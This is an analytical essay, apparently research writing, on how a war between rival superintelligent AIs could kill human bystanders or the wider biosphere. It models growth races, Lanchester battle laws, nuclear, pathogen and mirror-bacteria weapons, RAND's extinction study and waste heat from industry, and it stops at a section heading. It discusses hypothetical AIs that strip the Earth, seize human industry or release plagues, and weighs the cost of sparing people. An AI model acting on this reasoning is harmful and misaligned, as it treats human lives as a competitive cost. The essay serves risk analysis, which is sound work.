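These figures probably overstate the pressure, because they hold only if an AI that pauses can't start growing again. Mines and power plants are hard to hide, especially from a superintelligence. Suppose industry doubles every 30 days, and the AI notices within a day that its rival has not stopped. If it resumes growing at once, it still has 49.4% of their combined industry. Two AIs that could watch each other this closely would risk little by holding back. But the AI's only answer to cheating is to start stripping the Earth too, so people would be safe only while neither side cheated.

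### How a small lead could decide a war

A 48% share could lead to defeat if the two sides then fought. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester developed a simple model of battle in which small differences in numbers have very large effects.

Lanchester's square law describes battles in which every unit on each side can aim at any unit on the other. If the two sides have A and B units, and each unit on either side destroys k enemy units per hour, then A falls at the rate kB and B at the rate kA. A² and B² therefore both fall at the rate 2kAB, so A² − B² stays the same throughout the battle.

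After a pause of a tenth of a doubling time, the AI that paused is about 7% smaller than its rival. If the rival's force is 1, the smaller force is 0.933, and the difference between their squares is about 0.13. When the smaller force has been destroyed, the larger one therefore still has √0.13, or about 36%, of its original strength.

If both sides believed this calculation, they might never fight. In Fearon's model, an AI that is certain to win will accept only a deal that gives it nearly everything, because it will concede no more than it would save by avoiding the war. The weaker AI would lose almost its whole share whether or not they fought.

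But the square law assumes that each side commits everything at once, every survivor finds a new target immediately, and nobody retreats, hides or brings up reserves. It also assumes that both sides' weapons are equally effective, but a side with 7% fewer units could make up for it with weapons about 15% more effective. Defenders who fire from shelter have a similar advantage.

The law also fails if the two sides can't see each other and have to fire blindly into an area. Lanchester's equations then keep the difference between the two sides' numbers constant, rather than the difference between their squares, and the larger side wins with only 7% of its force left. These conditions are closer to the hidden, scattered war that Turchin and Denkenberger expect. An AI with only a small lead would have much less reason to attack if it would lose nearly everything it had on Earth even by winning.

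The evidence from real battles is mixed. Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954) found that the square law fitted American losses on Iwo Jima well. Lucas and Turkes (2004) tried several versions of Lanchester's law on the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and none fitted well. The example shows how much a small lead could matter under favourable conditions, but a surprise attack or a better weapon could easily matter more.

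### How fast could automated industry double?

No economy or industry today doubles its output quickly enough for a pause of a few days to matter. Over recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Robot production doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. Production of humanoid robots is doubling every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025, and the current supply of high-precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year.

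Growth could be much faster if machines did all the work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how quickly an economy could grow if it put all its output into expanding. Today there would be nobody to work in the extra factories. With robot workers, Binder finds that output could double roughly every year using American production methods from 2017. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, though it would stay well under two years. Doing without fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years than one.

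Growth would start more slowly than that. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double once AI can do all human cognitive work, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. He also assumes no new technology, so his estimate is conservative for a world with superintelligence.

His later work on energy, in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, drops that assumption. A power system cannot double much faster than it produces the energy needed to build a copy of itself. Today's solar power takes about a year to produce that much energy, largely because manufacturers make panels to last for decades. Binder designs a much flimsier system, with solar cells in a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and replace after a year. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, this system produces the energy needed to build it in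 about ten days. Once he includes the factories and the time needed to build them, the shortest doubling time is 16 days, and it ranges from about ten days to a month across his designs.

That is a limit on speed, and a real economy could be far slower. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but robots, vehicles and chips might not, since they need longer supply chains. When readers asked about chips, he replied as djbinder that he doubted they would be the bottleneck but had not looked into it in detail. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

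Tom Davidson gives similar estimates in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He puts the doubling time soon after human-level AI at about a year and considers doubling in weeks plausible at the limits of technology. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also from Forethought, he and William MacAskill discuss three phases. First AIs direct human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without human help, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom.

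Living things can multiply even faster. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* noted that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and suggested that an AI could grow its robots from something similar. Binder objects to such ideas because organisms like algae cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances, but he can't rule out doubling times of several days for tiny machines that do everything locally.

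The table applies the share formula to this range. The figures are illustrative arithmetic for two AIs that start out equal.

| Doubling time | Share after a 3-day pause | Share after a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49.9% | 48.6% |
| 30 days | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 days | 44.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 days | 33.3% | 0.1% |

If industry doubled every year, Christiano's pause of a couple of days would leave an AI a fraction of a per cent behind its rival, a gap much smaller than the uncertainties in any real war. A month's pause becomes serious when industry doubles every month or faster, because the AI that paused would be at most half its rival's size. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having double a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

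However, a pause can become a bigger disadvantage later if growth speeds up. An AI that loses three days while industry doubles once a year will still be three days behind when industry doubles once a week. How far its size falls short of its rival's depends on the doubling time at the moment of the showdown. Davidson uses a growth curve that would reach infinity on a fixed date if nothing stopped it. On that curve, an AI three days behind is about 1% smaller than its rival 300 days before that date, and half its rival's size three days before. In practice, some physical limit would stop the growth first, and an AI that was behind could catch up by copying its rival's inventions. Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others.

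### When restraint means growing more slowly

Protecting people might require permanently slower growth as well as a single pause. Giving up fossil fuels is the clearest example. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that with current technology and factories running at full capacity, the shortest possible doubling time is about seven months with fossil fuels and seventeen months with solar power (growth rates of 1.15 and 0.48 per year).

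If one AI burned coal and gas and its rival refused to, the ratio between them would almost double every year. The formula for exponential growth gives the AI that refused 34% of the total after one year and 12% after three. This disadvantage is much larger than a few days' delay, and it applies at the speeds for which the evidence is best. Binder's thin solar film would remove it, but only once somebody had developed and built the film. Until then, each side would have a strong reason to burn whatever fuel it could extract.

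Binder expects governments to face the same pressure. If the United States gave up automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from adopting it. He concludes that somebody would eventually adopt it. AIs might be better than governments at keeping agreements, but they would have less time to make them.

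### What people have that a combatant would want

At the start of a race, people would own nearly all of the world's productive physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, which Davidson values at about $400 trillion. An AI that started with $1 trillion of capital would have to double it almost nine times to build that much. If it seized a tenth of the world's capital instead, it would immediately gain the equivalent of five doublings, which would take five years at Binder's rate of one doubling a year. An AI in a hurry would therefore gain far more by taking over existing industry than by clearing a rainforest.

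At first this would protect only the workers the factories still needed. An AI could divert electricity, diesel and natural gas from farms and homes to arms factories, and many people could die of hunger or cold while the factories ran normally.

Cities also hold a lot of refined metal. Miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, whereas the wiring in a building is almost pure copper. If a combatant could not open new mines quickly enough, it might strip buildings for their metal. Stripping buildings would matter most during the first few doublings, because later there would be far more machinery than human cities ever held.

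Living things are a less attractive source of energy. Soares claimed from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That seems about right. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning it would release roughly as much energy as eight or nine days of sunlight on the world's land. But the fossil fuel reserves in Binder's tables contain nearly twice as much carbon, in a form that is much easier to burn. Forests are in more danger of being cleared for their land than of being burned for energy.

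### Is land the bottleneck?

Until near the end of their expansion, rivals would be short of machines and factories rather than land to put them on. Binder calculates the materials needed for solar power systems of various sizes, from 18 terawatts, roughly the power the world uses today, to 6,000 terawatts, which would take up all the land on Earth. Growing from the smallest to the largest takes a little over eight doublings, which is more than eight years at one doubling a year, or about four and a half months at his 16-day limit. On Binder's figures, the Sahara alone could supply about twenty times the power the world uses now.

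So an AI could go through the first four doublings without covering any fields. It would still need mines and chemical works, and their pollution could reach people, but it could choose sites far from most people and lose little by doing so.

The choice gets harder once the deserts are full of solar panels. Suppose two AIs each control half the world's land, and one covers all of its half with panels. If the other leaves a tenth of its land alone, roughly the share of the world's land planted with crops, it will have 47% of the total power. If it leaves half, so that many forests and grasslands survive too, it will have 33%. If it uses only an area the size of its half of the Sahara, it will have about 6%. Leaving room for people to grow food therefore gives up much less power than leaving the rest of nature alone, and an AI that cared slightly about humans might save the farmland and very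 little else.

Even then the farmland might be useless, since this comparison leaves out what so much industry would do to the temperature and the air. It also assumes solar power. If the AIs had fusion reactors, they would need much less land, and heat would probably limit them before land did.

### Space, and what happens when growth stops

The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a combatant planning more than a few years ahead would want to expand into space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists a race to grab resources beyond the Earth among the challenges that advanced AI could bring within a few years. If rivals left early enough, they might fight over the Moon and the asteroids, where nobody lives.

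The energy needed to leave the Earth is not a serious obstacle. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, slightly less than making a kilogram of aluminium, although rockets would need many times more because they waste most of their fuel's energy. An AI would not have to send much. If industry in space doubled as quickly as on Earth, a seed with a thousandth of the Earth's industrial capacity would grow to that full capacity in ten doublings.

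The seed would be useless in a war that was about to start. It would take rockets, chips and robots away from the fighting, and an AI that sent them too early could lose the Earth, along with every factory that might build a second seed. Nobody has estimated how early a superintelligence could build self-sufficient industry off the Earth. If it could do so after two or three doublings, it would have little reason to strip the planet. If it first needed a vast industrial base on Earth, rivals racing to leave would use up the planet's resources building one.

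Growth on Earth would eventually stop, which weakens Christiano's argument. An AI that paused for three days would fill the space available to it three days after the leader filled its own, and the two would then be equal again. Davidson makes the same point about countries: a country's lead in technology disappears once the others also reach the limits of what is possible. An AI that spared people would lose nothing permanent unless its rival used those three days to attack it, take its land or claim territory in space.

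A temporary lead could most easily become permanent in space. If each AI gets a share of the solar system in proportion to its size when it leaves the Earth, an AI with a 48% share on Earth gets 48% of the solar system, and an AI with some concern for people might well accept that. If the first to arrive can keep all others out, a lead of a few days could secure almost the entire solar system, and neither side could slow down for anyone's sake without risking losing it. Davidson considers a winner-takes-all contest plausible but does not try to settle the question.

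## Which weapons would kill bystanders?

An AI might have several reasons to attack a rival with a plague or a weapon that ruins harvests, even though AIs cannot catch diseases or starve. Some of these reasons are much more convincing than others. If rival AIs had no reason to use weapons that harm living things, bystanders would mainly have to fear attacks on hardware and the blackouts that follow.

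### Why harm people to beat a machine?

An AI might attack people because its rival may still need them. Technicians replace the rival's broken servers, engineers run its power stations, and researchers train its next version. Killing or disabling these people could stall the rival project without attacking its computers. The attacker might be able to prepare a pathogen to do this within weeks or months. But the other side would have its own AI, perhaps nearly as capable, to look for a treatment. The defender could also work openly, while the attacker would have to prepare in secret.

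A contagious disease would also be a crude way to kill the people a rival AI depends on. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Adding the staff of every AI laboratory, large data centre and power station would probably bring the number of people the rival could not do without to a few million, out of more than eight billion. If the attacker knew who they were, it could use drones, poison or bribes. A pathogen would make more sense if the attacker couldn't find them, or wanted the attack to look like a natural outbreak. Everyone else who caught the disease would be a collateral victim.

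An AI might also kill people to stop them from building more rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger attribute this motive to a young AI short of time, which would prefer simple, brutal plans because they take less computation to work out. They think such an AI could provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple bioweapon or release malicious code. With more advanced technology, such as its own nanomachines, it could probably take over without killing anyone. On this view, people are in most danger while AIs are only slightly more capable than humans.

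This motive is weaker in a war between superintelligences, because the enemy already exists and can design its own successors. Killing every human researcher would not remove that enemy. The winner would have the motive again, since even an AI with no rivals might prepare for hypothetical ones, as Turchin and Denkenberger point out, but any resulting deaths would come after the war.

Both motives also require that the attacker can do without people. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, pointed out this difficulty in a 2025 study of extinction risk. If an AI used drones to spread a virus, the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A plague is therefore useful only to an AI that no longer needs human workers and is fighting one that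 still does. Two AIs that developed at about the same speed might never differ in this way, or might do so only briefly.

Some weapons destroy machines and people alike, which is the most convincing reason to think a war between AIs would kill bystanders. If an AI used a nuclear weapon on a data centre, it would kill the people nearby whether or not it meant to harm them. Such weapons already exist. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Pistono and Yampolskiy's argument that an AI would avoid building a visible arsenal, and would either seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small and sophisticated, perhaps biological.

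### What a nuclear explosion does to computers and people

A 100-kiloton warhead, a common size in today's arsenals, wrecks most ordinary buildings within about three kilometres if it explodes at the right height. An attacker needs far less force than that to disable a data centre, as the drone strikes in the Gulf and Russia showed. A nuclear weapon would be worth using if the computers were deep underground, or if the attacker had minutes rather than days to disable them.

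A nuclear warhead would also be useful to an attacker that knew which district its rival was hiding in but not which building. One warhead can cover roughly 30 square kilometres, an area that would hold about 600,000 people at the population density of Paris. An AI that hid its hardware in cities would therefore give its enemy a reason to destroy whole districts.

If the same warhead explodes above the atmosphere, nobody on the ground feels a blast, but an intense radio pulse can damage electronics anywhere within the explosion's line of sight, an area that can be as large as a continent. The pulse forms when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off radio waves. A slower disturbance then drives currents through long power lines. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton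 bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites.

A superintelligence that expected an electromagnetic pulse could protect its computers with metal enclosures, which keep the pulse out, and fibre-optic cables, which don't pick it up. Homes, waterworks and most substations have no such protection. An attack on the AI's computers could leave them running on their own generators while the people around them faced a long blackout.

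Radiation also harms people much more than machines. Without medical care, a dose of about four gray (the gray is the standard unit of absorbed radiation) kills roughly half of people exposed to it. Ordinary computer chips usually survive at least ten times that dose. An attacker could use fallout to keep human repair crews away from a damaged site, but it would hardly hinder a rival's repair robots.

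### Soot and famine

Most bystanders in a nuclear war would probably die of hunger. The hot air above a big enough city fire carries smoke into the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly ten kilometres up. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere. Sunlight warms the black soot and lifts it higher, and winds spread it round the world. The soot blocks some of the sunlight, so temperatures and rainfall drop. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself, assumes that soot from northern cities would harm crops in both hemispheres.

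*Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022), by Xia and colleagues, contains the best-known estimate of the deaths. The team put six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, into a climate model. They used the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and used a separate model for fish catches. They then calculated how many people each country could still feed at the end of the second year. They assumed that international food trade had stopped, that people ate half of the crops that normally go to animals, and that each country gave as many people as possible just enough food to live on and the rest none.

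Four of their six scenarios appear below.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The largest scenario is a war between the United States and Russia, and the others are wars between India and Pakistan. In each row, famine kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions, and most of the famine deaths are in countries that no bomb hit. In the largest scenario, temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15 °C at the worst point, and crops supply about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war.

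These figures assume that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places. People could do better by switching to hardier crops or eating seaweed. But Xia and colleagues left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. A war between AIs would probably cut off fuel and fertiliser, so their estimates may be too low for a war that produced that much soot.

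Whether it would produce that much is disputed. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat after the 150-million-tonne scenario, lists the main unknowns: how many cities burn, how much smoke they produce and how much of it reaches the upper atmosphere. Nobody has data from a real nuclear winter, and of the two cities hit by atomic bombs in 1945, only Hiroshima had a firestorm.

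Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire itself for *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They based their city on a suburb of Atlanta and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so a war with 100 small warheads would not cause a nuclear winter. Xia's co-author Alan Robock and several colleagues objected that the suburb contained little to burn and that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, before a firestorm could fully develop. Reisner's team answered that a denser city would not change the result much.

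Real fires provide evidence for both sides of the debate over nuclear winter. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan, an early researcher of nuclear winter, had warned that such fires could damage harvests in South Asia, but the smoke stayed below about six kilometres and had little effect outside the region. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia did reach the stratosphere. *Black Carbon Lofts Wildfire Smoke High into the Stratosphere* (Yu et al., 2019) reports that sunlight lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Sunlight can therefore lift smoke, but it's still unclear how much of the smoke from a burning modern city would get high enough for this to matter.

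In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, the US National Academies traced the effects from the choice of targets through fire, smoke and climate to crops and society, and found large uncertainties at every step. They took the possibility of severe global effects seriously but did not produce their own estimate of the death toll. On this evidence, it is quite plausible that thousands of strikes on cities would cause a famine that killed billions, but the forecasts for a hundred small warheads are much less reliable.

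In a war between AIs, the choice of targets may matter more than the number of warheads. Many of the largest data centres are on the edges of cities or in open country, where there is little to burn. A hundred strikes there would produce much less soot than a hundred strikes on city centres. But refineries and fuel depots would burn well, and an AI might attack them to stop its rival's generators.

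Soot could also be a weapon against an AI. In the largest of Xia's scenarios, the sunlight reaching farmland falls by up to 130 watts per square metre, well over half the normal amount. An AI that ran on solar panels would lose much of its power for several years. If both sides relied on the sun, each would have a selfish reason not to burn cities. But an AI with its own nuclear reactors might burn them to cut a solar-powered rival's energy supply, causing a human famine as a side effect.

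### Why a pathogen outlasts its purpose

Unlike a bomb, a pathogen copies itself in everyone it infects. It stops spreading when it runs out of people it can reach and infect, regardless of whether its user has achieved anything. The disease would continue even if the war ended or the AI that released it lost. Similarly, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that autonomous weapons might go on killing after the AI in charge of them had broken down.

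A virus used against rabbits is an unusually clear example. Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, wanted to get rid of the rabbits on his walled estate west of Paris. In June 1952 he infected two of them with myxoma virus, which the Australian government was already using against rabbits. Fenner and Fantini's *Biological Control of Vertebrate Pests* (1999) reports that nearly all the rabbits on the estate were dead within weeks, but that the virus escaped. Within about two years it had killed at least nine in ten of the wild rabbits in France and reached Britain, and it still circulates today.

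The rabbits did not die out, even though the original strain killed more than 99% of those it infected in Australia. Weaker strains soon replaced it because rabbits that lived longer had more time to spread the virus. The surviving rabbits also bred more resistant young. A human pathogen might not weaken in the same way, since a disease that spreads before it kills faces less pressure to become mild. Still, whoever uses a pathogen can lose control of how deadly it is as well as where it spreads.

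No natural pandemic has come close to killing everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the influenza of 1918 killed around 50 million people, nearly 3% of humanity. Isolation can protect a population. American Samoa turned ships away in 1918 and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost more than a fifth of its population.

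Engineered pathogens could be worse than natural ones, because natural selection favours spreading but not killing, and a designer could aim for both. A designer could also release several diseases at once, which Turchin and Denkenberger call a "multipandemic". Immunity to one disease would give no protection against the others, and hospitals would have to treat them all at the same time. AI could help medicine too, but in a war the best AIs might be busy fighting, and laboratories might lose electricity.

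### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead. No one has made one, and it could not evolve from ordinary bacteria.

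In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or be unable to break it down. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not digest it. The scientists could not rule out that such an organism would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They estimated that making one was at least a decade away.

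A mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. However, the scientists replied that some common nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that an engineer could enable it to use more kinds of food. Some immune defences do not depend on handedness, so a body might also be better protected than the scientists fear. Nobody can test the danger directly without making the organism.

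Later assessments have mostly supported the warning. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. The same year, the biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that a living mirror cell was still a remote prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research on mirror molecules. But his argument is about human research, and a superintelligence might need far less than a decade to build a mirror cell. A moratorium would not bind it.

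An AI seems very unlikely to gain anything by using mirror bacteria in a war. They would spread too slowly to decide the fighting, and an ordinary pathogen would work faster against a rival's staff. The remaining risk is that an AI makes them for another purpose, such as keeping a weapon of last resort or producing drugs in bacteria that ordinary viruses can't infect, and a missile breaks open the building that holds them.

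### Could these weapons kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to answer this question. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would want to. They examined three routes to extinction.

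**Nuclear war.** RAND considered three ways an AI might start a nuclear war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive leaders with propaganda or fake sensor data, or it could break into the control systems. RAND found that some people would most likely survive even if the AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Humans are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The review *Extinction of the human species* also describes extinction as an unlikely direct result of nuclear war.

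**Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. RAND judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately. The team could not show that pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out either.

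**Geoengineering.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND found that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth too hot for people. It considered this a true extinction threat but was unsure what an AI would add to it.

RAND thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the three routes: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer adds that none of the extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". If he is right, a war between AIs might kill billions of bystanders but would not kill everyone unless one side was trying to.

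His reasons are much stronger for nuclear weapons and pathogens than for gases. People on remote islands would be just as hard to reach whatever the attacker intended, and an AI with no interest in them would not look for them. The Sociable reports that RAND ruled out accidental geoengineering because the work would have to be hidden from human observers, but an AI would not need to hide it once humans had lost power. The amount of gas required is a better reason to doubt that it would happen by accident. Manufacturers make only tens of thousands of tonnes a year of the longest-lived gases, so a few hundred million tonnes would take thousands of years to produce at that rate. Even an industry that had doubled eight times would take decades to leak that much.

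RAND's conclusion about nuclear war also depends on the size of today's arsenals. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s. Two AIs with automated factories could build many more, though they would probably prefer weapons that did less damage to things they wanted to keep.

The main gap in the evidence concerns combinations of weapons. RAND noted that a pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. It treated this as a plan that one determined attacker might follow. In a war between AIs, one side might release a disease while the other burned cities, and nobody would have to intend the combined result. A village could survive a pandemic by closing its roads if its fields still produced food, but after a nuclear winter its people would have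 to look for food among infected strangers. RAND also warned that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Extinction as a side effect still looks unlikely, because some communities would have both isolation and food, but evidence about each weapon separately can't rule it out.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, criticised the study on different grounds in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an advanced AI need not keep to three methods chosen by humans, and that conquerors rarely need to kill many people. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that won control with little violence could exterminate people later, by any means and over any length of time. This is a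 good objection to RAND's reassurance about AI in general, but it is less relevant to collateral deaths because it concerns what a victorious AI would decide to do to the people under its control.

### Useful weapons and deadly ones

The weapons that work best against a machine differ from those that would kill the most bystanders. The table gives rough judgements based on the evidence above and includes drones and missiles for comparison.

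| Weapon | Use against a machine rival | Harm to bystanders if used |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and missiles on known sites | High | Limited, unless they cause a long blackout |
| Nuclear strikes on remote sites | High for buried sites, otherwise excessive | Fallout, but probably little soot |
| Nuclear strikes on cities | High if the rival hides its hardware there | Up to billions, mostly through famine |
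| High-altitude nuclear explosion | Low if the rival has shielding | Potentially very high, through a long blackout |
| Engineered pathogen | Low unless the rival needs people | Up to billions |
| Persistent greenhouse gases | Very low, because they act slowly | Possibly everyone |
| Mirror bacteria | Almost none | Unknown, possibly much of life on Earth |

A weapon's expected harm depends on how likely an AI is to use it and how much damage it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war has a one in five chance of nuclear strikes on cities that kill two billion people, and a one in a hundred chance of a pathogen that kills six billion. The expected deaths are 400 million from the nuclear strikes and 60 million from the pathogen. Nuclear strikes on cities probably have the highest expected harm, because they are useful against hidden hardware, the warheads already exist and the resulting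 famine could reach almost every country. Pathogens would rank higher if one AI no longer needed human workers but its rival still did. The bottom two weapons in the table could be the deadliest, but an AI trying to defeat another machine would have almost no reason to choose them.

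## What would it take to destroy the biosphere as well as humanity?

Killing every human would be much easier than killing everything else. People are a single species that depends on farms and breeds slowly, whereas bacteria live in rock kilometres underground. A war between AIs could ruin only the economy, or it could leave a dead planet. If it killed most other life, the most plausible cause would be heat from the combatants' own industry rather than any weapon.

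### Four outcomes

Civilisation collapses if large-scale trade, industry and government disappear but people survive. Human extinction means every person dies. A worse event would kill most animal and plant species, which this section calls the loss of most complex life. Sterilisation means nothing survives, including microbes.

| Outcome | Closest past event | Event that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
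| Collapse of civilisation | Regional collapses, such as that of the Classic Maya cities | A worldwide blackout lasting a year or more |
| Human extinction | None | Several engineered diseases combined with a global famine |
| Loss of most complex life | The Chicxulub impact, 66 million years ago | Rapid warming of 10 °C or more |
| Sterilisation | Possibly giant impacts, more than four billion years ago | Evaporation of the oceans, if the rock below also overheated |

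The Chicxulub asteroid, which hit what is now Mexico, was about ten kilometres across. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) reports that the impact wiped out about 75% of species and all land animals heavier than 25 kilograms except a few cold-blooded ones. But about 90% of bony fish species survived, and the deep sea was largely unaffected.

Most estimates of the energy of the Chicxulub impact lie between 10²³ and 10²⁴ joules. All the world's nuclear weapons together would release roughly 10¹⁹ joules, at least ten thousand times less. Energy is an imperfect guide because both events would do much of their killing by blocking sunlight, but the difference in soot is also large. *On transient climate change at the Cretaceous–Paleogene boundary due to atmospheric soot injections* (Bardeen et al., 2017) simulated the aftermath of the impact with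 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as in the worst of Xia's nuclear scenarios. A nuclear war with today's arsenals would therefore probably leave most species alive.

Sterilising the Earth would take far more energy. Tardigrades are microscopic animals that can survive extreme cold, pressure and radiation. Sloan and colleagues concluded that killing them all would require heating the oceans by about 100 °C. Each degree takes 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, so the total is 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 150 years.

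Even evaporating the oceans might not be enough. *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth* (Citron and Stewart, 2022) points out that microbes deep underground could survive it. Only melting the Earth's whole surface would be certain to kill everything. The paper's simulations suggest that evaporating the oceans would take an impactor more than 700 kilometres across, and melting the surface would take one 2,000 to 2,700 kilometres across.

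### Heat from industry

Nearly all the energy that factories, computers and vehicles use ends up as heat. At present this heat hardly affects the planet's temperature, because humans use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, six thousand times as much. But human energy use would only have to double about twelve and a half times to equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

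The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how hot a planet would get if its energy use kept growing. A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds heat equal to a fraction q of the absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature is T (288 kelvin, or 15 °C, for the Earth), then

warming = T × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

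The table applies this formula to three levels of heat. The times are illustrative and start from humanity's present energy use.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings needed | Time if energy use doubles yearly | Time if it doubles monthly | Eventual warming, before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 6 years | 6 months | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 9 | 9 years | 9 months | 7 °C |
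| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 years | About a year | 54 °C |

A common variant of the calculation uses 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth appears to have from space, and gives 0.6, 6 and 48 °C. Balbi and Lingam found that if energy use grew by 1% a year, as in a slow human economy, the planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years. The doubling times Binder considers possible would shorten this to a decade or less.

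The real warming would be greater, because heat melts ice and adds water vapour to the air, which traps more heat. An extra 1% is about 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the 2.7 watts that human greenhouse gases add today. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts, to warm the Earth by roughly 3 °C. At that ratio, 1% more heat would eventually cause about 2 °C of warming and 10% more would cause nearly 20 °C, although the ratio may not hold so far from today's climate.

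Balbi and Lingam cite simulations of food webs in which a rapid rise of about 6 °C was enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. A rise of 12 °C would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. Extra heat of 10% would therefore probably destroy most complex life if it lasted. Industry would reach that level after about nine doublings.

### Why 100% is much worse than 54 °C

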